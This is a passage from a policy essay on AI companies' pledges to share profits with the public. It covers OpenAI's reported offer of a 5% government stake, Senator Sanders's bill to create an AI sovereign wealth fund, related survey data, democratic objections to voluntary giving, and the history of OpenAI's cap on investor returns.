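The talks were still "very preliminary" on 2 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had made little progress on a national wealth fund since Trump first raised the idea in February 2025. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement since.

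### Why give people shares?

The best argument for a public stake is that its value grows with the companies. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, a stake now worth $42.6 billion would be worth $426 billion, without a new law or new negotiations. Wages aren't tied to the value of AI companies and may even fall as it rises, so owning shares would give workers some protection against the technology that threatens their jobs.

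Donated shares also answer a common objection to an American wealth fund, since the government wouldn't have to borrow to accept them. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, and the fund now holds more than $390,000 for each citizen. The United States runs a deficit, so economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow the money to invest, as Prospect notes.

The company's existing shareholders still bear the cost, and one of OpenAI's largest is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, a 26% stake, which is what the Foundation held after the recapitalization, would shrink to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion at The Fulcrum's valuation. Part of the gift to Americans would therefore come out of money already set aside for a charitable mission that isn't limited to Americans.

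The last advantage is speed. Congress may take years to write a tax on AI profits, whereas handing over shares needs only an agreement between a company and the government. In August 2025, for example, the government acquired 9.9% of Intel by turning grants into shares. Paying dividends to the public would probably still require an act of Congress, but the shares could gain value in the meantime.

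At today's prices, though, the payments would be tiny. A fund with $800 billion that paid out 4% a year would distribute $32 billion, or about $130 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's 2021 proposal. The taxes he proposed then would have funded payments roughly a hundred times as large. Alaska is paying each resident $1,200 in 2026 because its $91 billion fund serves fewer than a million people. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so $32 billion would replace less than 0.3% of their pay.

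There is still a case for starting now, because the fund is meant to matter most in a future where AI companies are worth many times what they are today and far fewer people can live on their wages. But even a tenfold rise in the shares would lift the payment only to about $1,300 a year, which is useful but far less than a salary. A 5% gift can therefore supplement taxes on AI companies but not replace them.

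### Asking for a law and making a commitment

Altman and Amodei have a good reason to ask for laws that cover every firm. A company that gave away shares on its own would face the same disadvantage with investors as a lone signatory of the windfall clause. Anthropic similarly argues in its framework that a firm that slows job losses from automation on its own loses business to firms that don't. A law would remove that disadvantage and raise far more money than one company could.

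But a company that supports a future tax can change its mind when legislators introduce a bill with a rate and a start date. Judging these proposals as pledges means asking what the company would owe if no law passed.

Newsday reported that Anthropic pledged $200 million for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies. Anthropic has since made worker stakes in AI-driven growth one of five research priorities for that money. The research could improve a later law, but it doesn't give workers a stake. The fund Anthropic announced in October for its own shares is a separate pledge.

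| Proposal | Who must act before the public receives anything | What the company has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund, 2021 | Congress | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | Policymakers and AI companies together | Nothing to the fund, only small research grants |
| Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Congress | $200 million for research |
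| OpenAI's reported offer of a stake | OpenAI and the administration, perhaps with other AI companies | Nothing until they agree on terms |

OpenAI's offer comes closest to binding the company itself. A completed gift would do well on most of the five tests, because the number of shares would be fixed, OpenAI would no longer control them, and the government would gain a stockholder's right to sue the directors. But the gift would be small compared with the tax Altman himself proposed in 2021, under which a company would hand over about 5% of its shares every two years.

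Whether OpenAI's offer can be relied on depends largely on whether it would give its stake before its rivals give theirs. Axios reported that the goal was for other AI companies to give similar stakes. If OpenAI's gift depends on theirs, a single reluctant rival could block it, and OpenAI would keep its shares while still getting credit for the offer. Otherwise, OpenAI could give the shares as soon as the government agreed to accept them.

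Altman has faced this criticism before. A HackerNoon response to his essay argued that he should have tested the idea on OpenAI in 2019. The return cap that OpenAI adopted that year bound the company but gave citizens no shares.

A company could ask for a law and still make a binding commitment. For example, OpenAI could sign a contract to transfer 5% of its shares to a public fund if Congress created one and required the same of its competitors. The contract would cost OpenAI nothing unless Congress acted, and it wouldn't put the company at a disadvantage. It would also make it much harder for OpenAI to oppose the law later. None of these proposals includes such a commitment.

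### Are the companies buying insurance?

The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suspects that the offer is a good deal for OpenAI. He argues in Prospect that giving up 5% of the company could protect it from three threats, the first of which is regulation. A government that held hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would hesitate to restrict the companies because it would lose money. He points to Norway, which has strong environmental policies but still issues licenses for oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

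The second threat is competition. A government with a stake in American AI companies might be more willing to ban cheaper Chinese models on national security grounds. The third is financial losses. Zuckerman doubts that AI companies earn enough to justify their spending, and he finds their finances hard to understand because they invest in one another. Under one deal announced in 2025, Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. If the boom ended, a government that owned shares would have a reason to rescue the companies. Zuckerman suggests that the public might see the stake as a bribe.

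The timing somewhat supports his argument. Tom's Hardware pointed out that news of the 5% offer came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised other possible motives, such as winning government contracts or Trump's friendship. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, objects that a fund would give Trump's loyalists more power and that even debating it helps promote an AI bubble.

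The best reply is that the government already has a larger interest in these companies than a 5% stake would give it. It collects $21 in federal tax on each $100 of taxable corporate profit, while a 5% shareholder's portion of the remaining $79 would be about $4. Seven technology companies with large AI investments also make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 index, so a crash would hurt millions of people's savings with or without a public stake. Officials still delayed GPT-5.6 and restricted Anthropic's models, even while they were discussing stakes.

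That reply is fairly strong against the fear that regulation would collapse, but weaker on competition. The government taxes every profitable firm at the same rate, whereas a stake in a few named companies would give it a reason to favor them over newcomers. As for losses, the public couldn't lose money it never invested, though households that had come to expect a dividend might press for a rescue.

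Zuckerman's suspicion also fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to be able to block dangerous ones, which would be strange if he were trying to avoid regulation. He also worries that AI may soon be too powerful to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. He doesn't discuss government stakes in the essay, but an agency that both regulated AI companies and managed the public's shares in them would be a weaker check.

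The design of the fund could reduce the conflict. Congress could give the shares to an independent manager with no role in regulating AI, and require the manager to sell them gradually and buy a broad mix of investments. In its April paper, OpenAI also calls for diversified assets. Bessent's plan could increase the conflict if the accounts had to keep the AI shares, because millions of families would then have a financial stake in the success of a few companies.

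## The democratic objection to sharing at the companies' discretion

Some critics would object to the pledges even if the companies kept them all. In an interview with the Associated Press (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders imagined people like Altman and President Trump deciding to be "nice guys" and "buy off the public" with 5%. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies and to have a vote on what they do. Getting the full 5% would not satisfy him, because the people paying it would have chosen the amount.

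Critics seldom set the argument out in full, but it has four steps:

1. AI companies' gains rest partly on things the public supplied, such as writing, research and infrastructure.
2. When gains are large enough to reshape people's lives, those people have a claim to a say in how to share them.
3. A gift gives them no say if the giver can set its size, choose its uses or stop it.
4. So even a generous pledge that a company keeps in full leaves their claim unmet.

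A contract that fixed the amount, ruled out amendments and let a charity sue for the money would do much to ease the fear that a company will break its promise. It wouldn't answer the four-step argument, because the company would have written the terms and the people affected would have had no part in them. Similarly, a long record of paying on time is evidence that a company's pledge is reliable, but it doesn't answer the argument, because the company would still decide its next pledge alone.

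### What the public contributed

AI companies built their models from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. Sanders starts from this point in his New York Times essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He quotes Altman's remark that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience" and knowledge. *Tell Congress*, a petition by the campaign group MoveOn, adds labor and infrastructure to the list.

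Sanders compares this knowledge to oil, which Norway and Alaska used to build public funds. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Norway and Alaska had legal rights to their oil, while no government owns the sum of human writing. Burning oil also uses it up, whereas everyone else can still read a book after a company trains a model on it. The book's author may lose income, though, if the model competes with her.

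Every business relies on things the public paid for. A bakery uses public roads and hires people who learned to read in public schools, but few people conclude that the public should own half of it rather than tax it. Sanders could reply that human writing is the main ingredient of a language model and that the companies took it without permission. But the most direct remedy for that would be to pay the writers. Equal payments to all Americans would go to many people whose work the companies never used, and would give a novelist no more than anyone else. The public's contribution is a good reason to give it something, but doesn't determine whether it should get 5% or 50%, or whether it should hold shares at all.

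Some of the harm from AI also falls on the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that Anthropic's share prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, and says most of the people harmed neither consented nor benefited. His examples include a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying too much on an algorithm, and a content moderator in Kenya whose job labeling toxic material was traumatic.

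These costs may give people a stronger claim to a say than the use of their work as training data does. A translator who loses her job to AI has a grievance whether or not a company trained a model on her work. The costs are also an argument for rules about how companies build and sell AI, which a share of the profits would not provide.

### Why a gift can be a form of power

Defenders of the pledges can answer that voters already have a say through Congress, which sets the tax on corporate profits and could raise it at any time. Anything Anthropic or OpenAI gives away is in addition to that tax, so a company's fund doesn't reduce voters' say.

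The answer is sound as long as Congress is free to act, but Sanders doubts that it is. He told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend money against their opponents in elections gets in the way of talks with their executives, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues had the same worry about a company with windfall profits. If they are right, Congress may be least able to tax AI companies when their profits are largest.

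Philosophers have studied the same problem in philanthropy. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in his book *Just Giving* (2018) that a very large gift is an exercise of power and so deserves scrutiny as well as thanks. A foundation with billions of dollars can decide which public problems get attention. Voters can't remove its trustees, and it has no customers to lose. Taxpayers often help pay for its choices, too. If a company deducts a $100 million gift from its taxable profit, the US Treasury collects $21 million less.

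Reich thinks foundations might still serve democracy, and he does not conclude that they should close. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to his work, quotes his statement that "Foundations are plutocratic", meaning that they give people power because of their wealth. It also describes two democratic roles he thinks they might play. They can promote pluralism, by paying for public goods that the government neglects, and discovery, by running experiments that last longer than politicians can wait. For example, a foundation could pay a basic income in ten towns for twenty years to study its effects, which is much longer than a senator's six-year term.

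Both defenses fit a windfall less well than they fit a foundation that adds a little to what the government does. Pluralism needs many donors with different ideas, but a windfall would by definition go to very few companies. Experiments are most useful when somebody else can copy the successes on a larger scale, but a donor that controls much of the available money may have no larger partner to do that. Even the sums that AI has already produced are straining charities' ability to use them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an introduction to a July 2026 discussion with Reich, repeats Nan Ransohoff's comparison of the new money to 100 GiveWells. GiveWell is a nonprofit that finds and funds highly effective charities.

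Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, is more concerned with the relationship between donors and recipients. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that donors can do good and still treat recipients as less than equals by substituting their own judgment for the recipients' on matters the recipients are entitled to decide. If laid-off workers ask for cash and a company pays for coding courses instead, Saunders-Hastings would see a problem in the company making that choice for them, even if the courses turned out to be the better option.

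Early signs of this unease have appeared around the OpenAI Foundation. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that nonprofits were questioning its independence and accountability. Vox noted that several of the foundation's early grants went to members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The grants might show that the foundation is willing to support its critics. They also give those critics a reason to be careful about what they say before the next round, though Vox doesn't report that any of them held back.

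### Depending on someone kind

The philosopher Philip Pettit has explained why having to be careful in this way might matter even if nothing bad ever happens. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom. He objects to defining freedom as the absence of interference, as many people do, because an enslaved person whose kind and lazy master never gives an order would then count as free.

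Pettit thinks the slave of a kind master is not free. The master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to watch his moods and stay in his favor. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one person has the power to interfere in another's choices, and the other has no control over how that power is used. The master's kindness makes the slave's life much better, but the domination can end only if the master's power changes.

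A company that shares profits at its own discretion can reasonably be said to dominate the recipients only when they can't do without the money and have nowhere else to get it. If a stranger gives someone $100 every Christmas and one year stops, he hasn't dominated her. She is worse off than she hoped, but he has not interfered in her choices.

That isn't true of any AI company's giving today. Even a 5% government stake in six large technology companies would pay each American adult only about $130 a year, too little to make anyone depend on Altman's goodwill. But the pledges are meant for a future in which AI may have taken over much of the work people rely on for income. If a company's payments covered the rent of 50 million people, its directors would have something close to the power Pettit describes. The domination objection is therefore weak now but would grow stronger with the size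 of the windfall.

A government that pays benefits also has power over people. Congress can cut Social Security, for example. Pettit answers that public power doesn't dominate citizens if they share equally in controlling it, through elections, courts and the right to protest. This leaves open how well any real government meets that standard, and much of the dispute over Sanders's bill depends on that question.

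### A company that gives away half its profits

To see how much of the objection still applies when a company behaves extremely well, suppose that Larch, the imaginary AI company, earns $400 billion a year and gives half of it away. It has never missed a payment, it publishes its accounts, and it hires the best economists it can find to choose which projects to fund. No law or contract requires any of this, and nobody outside the company can change it.

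Suppose a call center that employed a third of a small town closes because of software made by Larch, an AI company. Larch pays for two years of retraining for everyone who worked there, but most residents would rather have cash and a hospital that stays open. They can write to Larch, which will probably read the letter carefully, but they can't outvote its directors. Five years later, a new chief executive correctly concludes that malaria nets save more lives per dollar than retraining, and ends the program.

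Larch's defenders have a strong point. If voters had controlled the $200 billion, they might have spent it on tax cuts for people who were already comfortable, and the children whom the nets saved would have died. Most of those children couldn't have voted in Larch's country anyway. Critics can reply that voters may also choose well, and that a company as careful as Larch will be rare. But where those replies fail, critics must be willing to accept somewhat worse results to give people a say. Some would, just as most people accept that a country should elect its government even when a panel of experts would govern better.

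Two changes to Larch's arrangements would meet the easiest parts of the objection, though neither would give the town a vote. If Larch signed an irrevocable contract to share half its profits, no later chief executive could cut the total, but the town would still depend on her choice of projects. If an independent charity chose the projects, Larch would lose that power, but residents would have to persuade the charity instead.

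Equal payments to everyone would do more to meet the objection. If a trust had to divide the $200 billion equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get nearly $600 a year. Nobody would have to apply for the money or please anyone to keep getting it. The public would still have had no say in Larch's decision to give half rather than two thirds, and couldn't change the share later, but that is a much smaller complaint than the town's. The democratic objection is most serious when a company keeps control of the money and can change its plans, and is much weaker against an irrevocable promise of equal payments to everyone.

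### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders wants Congress to set the public's share. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI business.

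The companies would have to issue new shares until the government owned half. If a company had 100 million shares, it would create another 100 million for the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A 26% stake like the one the OpenAI Foundation held after the recapitalization would become 13%. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the fund an equal number so that the public's half wouldn't shrink. Because the fund would receive the same mix of share types as everyone else, a founder couldn't keep control by holding special shares with extra votes.

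A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally risk a lawsuit if they knowingly sacrifice shareholders' interests, but the bill would protect the commission's directors when they put these goals first. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

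*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each person in the country.

The fund probably couldn't pay so much at first. Under the bill, no payout may require selling shares, and Roll Call reported that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Since the public would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders admits that many AI firms aren't profitable yet. In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), the blogger Cameron points out that a 5% payout is about ten times what technology shares typically yield. At a tenth of the planned rate, each person would get about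 $100.

Cameron also doubts the $7 trillion figure, because investors would pay less for companies that the government had half taken over to slow them down. Sanders told the Associated Press that taxpayers wouldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst, which is true in the sense that they would have paid nothing for the shares. But AI shares in people's retirement accounts would lose around half their value when the tax took effect. Most of the loss would fall on the richest Americans, who own nearly all stocks.

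The bill would give citizens less of a legal right than its supporters suggest. Sanders's office says the bill would "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's life. But the text only authorizes Congress to spend the money on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing, "in such manner as Congress may provide". A later Congress could decide to send no checks, and no individual could sue for her $1,000.

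The bill therefore moves discretion from company directors to elected politicians. Critics of the pledges still see that as a large improvement, because voters can remove a senator who cancels their payment. Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now".

Sanders's bill has little chance of passing soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor of the bill, S. 4825, and shows no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

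### What the 69% survey found

The idea is much more popular with the public than with senators. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, and several news outlets reported the figure in July 2026. Verasight, a survey company founded by academic researchers, questioned 1,690 US adults between 18 and 29 June and named no outside sponsor.

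The survey asked whether people supported proposed legislation that would require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Respondents saw one of two versions at random, only one of which mentioned Sanders. The 69% comes from the version without his name, and support fell to 64% when he was mentioned.

| Group | Support when the question didn't name Sanders |
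|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% |
| Independents | 77% |
| Republicans | 59% |
| All adults | 69% |

Naming Sanders reduced Republican support to 48%. But the overall difference of five points could be due to chance, because Verasight's margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample implies about 4 points for each half and between 5 and 6 for the gap between them. A clear majority was in favor whether or not Sanders was named.

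The result is hard to interpret because the question, as Verasight reports it, doesn't mention any cost, such as the effect on retirement savings, or the power that government-appointed directors would have. It also doesn't offer an alternative, and many of the same people might have preferred an ordinary tax or even a voluntary gift from the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, made the proposal sound harsher than the question did by writing of "forcing" companies to hand over stock, while Gizmodo quoted the survey's own word, "require". Stanciuc also listed the survey's wording among the reasons for caution.

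Other answers in the survey fit the democratic objection better than the 69% does. Verasight asked who should have the final word in disputes over AI safety, and 49% chose the government while 15% chose the companies. Only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, just 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Many Americans want the government to have authority over AI companies but don't have much confidence in how it would use that authority.

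### Could a government misuse its stake?

The survey's mixed answers reflect a difficulty for the critics. If the problem is unaccountable power, giving the government half of every large AI company could make it worse.

Sanders's bill tries to guard against this. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, the president could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do the job, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. They couldn't own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission. But the president would choose every commissioner from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. When one party holds the White House and both chambers, as the Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill, its leaders would pick all seven commissioners, including the three or more who must come from outside the party.

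The American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning think tank, raises an antitrust objection to the bill. American law forbids the same person from serving on the boards of two competing companies, because competitors could use a shared director to coordinate. Under the bill, one commission would send directors to every large AI company with the same instructions. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank asks how anyone could enforce that when all the directors have the same goals. If every one of them voted to delay automating call centers, which Sanders might welcome, it would be hard to say whether they had coordinated or had each done their job.

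Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with so much at stake would have every reason to make sure the companies never fail. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

The government's existing investments give some idea of how it might handle AI shares. It has made 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, says the income goes back to the government without a defined use, and he sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI. A good fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, and he fears that Washington is short of all three.

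Critics of the pledges can accept most of this and still prefer a public fund. A bad commission would have to publish its votes, and a later Congress could replace or abolish it. Outsiders have no comparable way to remove the directors of a private company. This reply has merit, but it depends on elections working well enough to correct mistakes, and a party that controlled the leading AI companies might win elections more easily.

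### Would the state regulate AI less?

Ethan Zuckerman suspects that a 5% stake would win OpenAI lighter regulation, and that concern applies more strongly to a 50% stake. Corporate tax already gives the government $21 of each $100 of AI profit, more than a 5% stake would. Under Sanders's bill, the public would also own half the shares, and so have an interest in half of the remaining $79, or $39.50. That would raise its total interest from $21 to about $60.

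In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier's main objection to the senator's plan is that a public fund would have the same interest in company profits as private investors. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they argue, the fund would gain as much per share as any private investor, so its managers would promote chip sales just as eagerly. They point out that American public pension funds already own large stakes in companies, and that the funds' duty to make money has overwhelmed any wish to use those stakes for the public's benefit.

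The senator's bill partly addresses this. Unlike pension managers, who have to put returns first, the commission's directors could put safety or workers ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. But Congress would both write the safety laws and spend the payouts. The bill ties the payouts to the fund's market value, so a law that cut AI share prices by 20% would eventually cut a $1,000 payment to $800. Members of Congress would have to explain that to their voters, and the commission's list of goals wouldn't make it easier.

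### Would an ordinary tax do the job better?

The senator wants public ownership both to share the money and to influence how companies develop AI. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pursue these aims separately. They would share the money through taxes, such as a tax on tokens or Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use. To influence development, they would have governments build their own models and offer them to the public, which would press private companies to match the public models' standards. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they rate it far ahead on transparency and sustainability.

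Cameron thinks a single fund can't achieve both aims, because the government would have to sell its shares to spend their value and would then lose its votes. That overstates the conflict, since a shareholder can collect dividends and still vote. The two aims still conflict to some degree, because a commission that slowed AI development would probably have smaller dividends to hand out.

Taxes have advantages over a public shareholding, because governments know how to collect them and no official has to sit on a company's board. But a tax on energy or tokens does not rise with profits. If a company found a way to earn ten times as much from the same computing power, its energy tax wouldn't change, while the value of a public shareholding would rise. The companies could also pass much of the tax on to their customers. A tax on profits would track the windfall more closely, although profits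 are easier to hide.

A tax would answer the democratic objection as well as a public shareholding would, because voters' representatives would set the rate and companies would have to pay it. The objection therefore supports a law, but not public ownership in particular. Sanders has a further argument for public ownership, which is that the public should be able to stop harmful decisions from inside the boardroom. Regulation could also stop many of those decisions, and 81% of people in Verasight's survey wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system.

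### What about the rest of the world?

The findings in Sanders's bill say that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that the wealth must benefit humanity, but the bill directs the money toward the needs of people in the United States. A novelist in Nigeria whose books helped to train a model would receive nothing, and neither would the Kenyan moderator in Chakravorti's example.

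The same $350 billion divided among everyone alive would come to a little over $40 each, which would matter very little to most Americans but a good deal to someone living on $3 a day. Private pledges can reach such people more easily, as the windfall clause was meant to. The bill would also reduce that kind of giving, since it would halve the stakes of the OpenAI Foundation and other charitable shareholders.

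Supporters of the bill could reply that other countries can tax AI companies' sales to their own citizens, and that Congress could spend part of the money abroad. But small countries may find it difficult to tax a company they depend on, and foreign aid is seldom popular with voters. The objection is strongest against the bill as an alternative to the windfall clause, because most of the people affected by AI live outside the United States. If they have a claim to a say, an American election gives them no more say than an American company does.

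### Do voluntary offers delay a law?

A pledge might weaken the case for legislation by making it seem unnecessary, but it might also help the case by making an unfamiliar idea respectable. No published research appears to have measured either effect for AI companies' pledges.

The best evidence for delay comes from environmental policy. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs, then asked them what they wanted the government to do. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

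If people react to profit-sharing in the same way, pledges could help the companies avoid a much larger tax. But the voluntary programs in those experiments were offered in place of regulation, while Altman and Amodei have asked for legislation. The major AI companies also haven't made a joint pledge so far. A deal in which they all gave the government 5% would much more closely resemble the cases where Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect.

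Amodei openly wants to influence the law before others write it. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he urged billionaires to support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". A critic could take this as an attempt to get a milder tax, but it is still an argument for passing one.

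There is also some direct evidence that the companies' proposals helped the case for public ownership. In his bill, Sanders cites OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and Anthropic's discussion of sovereign wealth funds as proof that industry leaders support the idea, though he overstates Anthropic's commitment. The companies had made it harder for opponents to dismiss public ownership as a fringe idea, and within three months of OpenAI's paper, a president, a socialist senator and most people in a national survey had shown interest in some form of it.

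That interest has not yet produced a law, and the companies' support has been weakest on the details. When Altman met Sanders, they remained far apart on how large the public's stake should be, according to people in the room cited by the Associated Press. Cameron also points to a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any plan to give the government 5%. Trump told TIME in October that he might still take a stake.

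Verasight told a random subset of its survey respondents that the proposal came from Sanders. It could just as easily have tested whether knowing about the companies' pledges changes support for a law, by describing the pledges to a random subset before asking the question and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

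## What became of OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI's return cap was a term in signed contracts, whereas Sanders's bill and Altman's offer of a government stake are still proposals. The cap lasted from March 2019 until the company removed it in October 2025. No other windfall pledge by a leading AI company has yet become expensive to keep.

### The terms in 2019

OpenAI adopted the cap when it created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI said the first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The cap also applied to employees' stakes, and OpenAI negotiated each limit separately.

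OpenAI (2024) later wrote that the first round raised more than $100 million. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so those investors could collect more than $10 billion before reaching their limit. TechCrunch reported early doubts about whether the new company would differ much from other AI startups. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, expected the company to earn so much that the limit would look small. If OpenAI succeeded, he wrote, "all but a fraction is returned to the world" (quoted in Garrison Lovely, *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Obsolete).

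The contracts had some safeguards. Investors and employees signed a statement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

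OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months after the first round, under a different cap from the 100-times investors, according to Fortune (2019). In 2021 Altman said the multiple was "single digits now", which the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* takes to refer to new investments. The post concludes that OpenAI tended to negotiate caps with investors rather than set a single one. Outsiders who assumed a 100-times cap were therefore wrong about most of the money OpenAI raised.

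### Who would be paid first

Fortune (2023) saw documents describing the agreed order of payments to OpenAI's investors, which lawyers call a waterfall, as Microsoft prepared to bring its total investment to $13 billion. Once OpenAI made a profit, a group called the "first close partners" would recover their investment. Then 75% of profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its own.

After that, Microsoft would have a 49% stake, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%, according to a Semafor report that Fortune cited. Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Venture capital firms that were buying employees' shares at the time could receive up to $150 billion. The nonprofit would own whatever remained once the others had reached their limits.

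On those terms, the nonprofit would have waited a long time. If Microsoft took 49% of profits after recovering its $13 billion, OpenAI would have had to pay out roughly another $160 billion before Microsoft reached its limit. The nonprofit would have received 2% of that, or about $3 billion. OpenAI had expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022, the year before.

### A cap that could rise by 20% a year

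The limits were also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist cited in the forum post on the cap. The post adds that OpenAI had never discussed or acknowledged the change.

Evidence for the increase came out in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that the $92 billion figure appeared in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, including a memo to the board from the company's president, Brad Smith. According to testimony reported by GeekWire, a footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025.

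Because the 20% increases compound, Microsoft's limit would have been about $191 billion after four increases, $570 billion after ten and $3.5 trillion after twenty. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never have reached the limit, and American shares have returned only about half that over the long run. The cap would still have mattered if OpenAI had grown extremely fast and paid out its profits early. Otherwise, the nonprofit might never have received more than its 2%.

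The memo is evidence only of Microsoft's terms, and other investors may have had different ones. Still, OpenAI seems to have weakened its best-known pledge by early 2023, nearly two years before it published any plan to drop it, and the public learned of the change from journalists.

### From the first plan to the recapitalization

By September 2024, Altman was telling European officials that OpenAI couldn't raise money without a new corporate structure, according to Semafor. Microsoft had been telling competition regulators that it owned no part of OpenAI and had only a right to capped profits.

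OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of those shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI had estimated in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By the time of the plan, OpenAI needed far more, and it said that investors supplying such sums wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

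Under that plan the nonprofit would have lost control of the company as well as its claim to the excess profits. Opponents, including former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they complained that OpenAI had never explained how the change would serve its charitable purpose, and asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

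On 5 May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the company (OpenAI, 2025). But in a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with one in which "everyone has stock".

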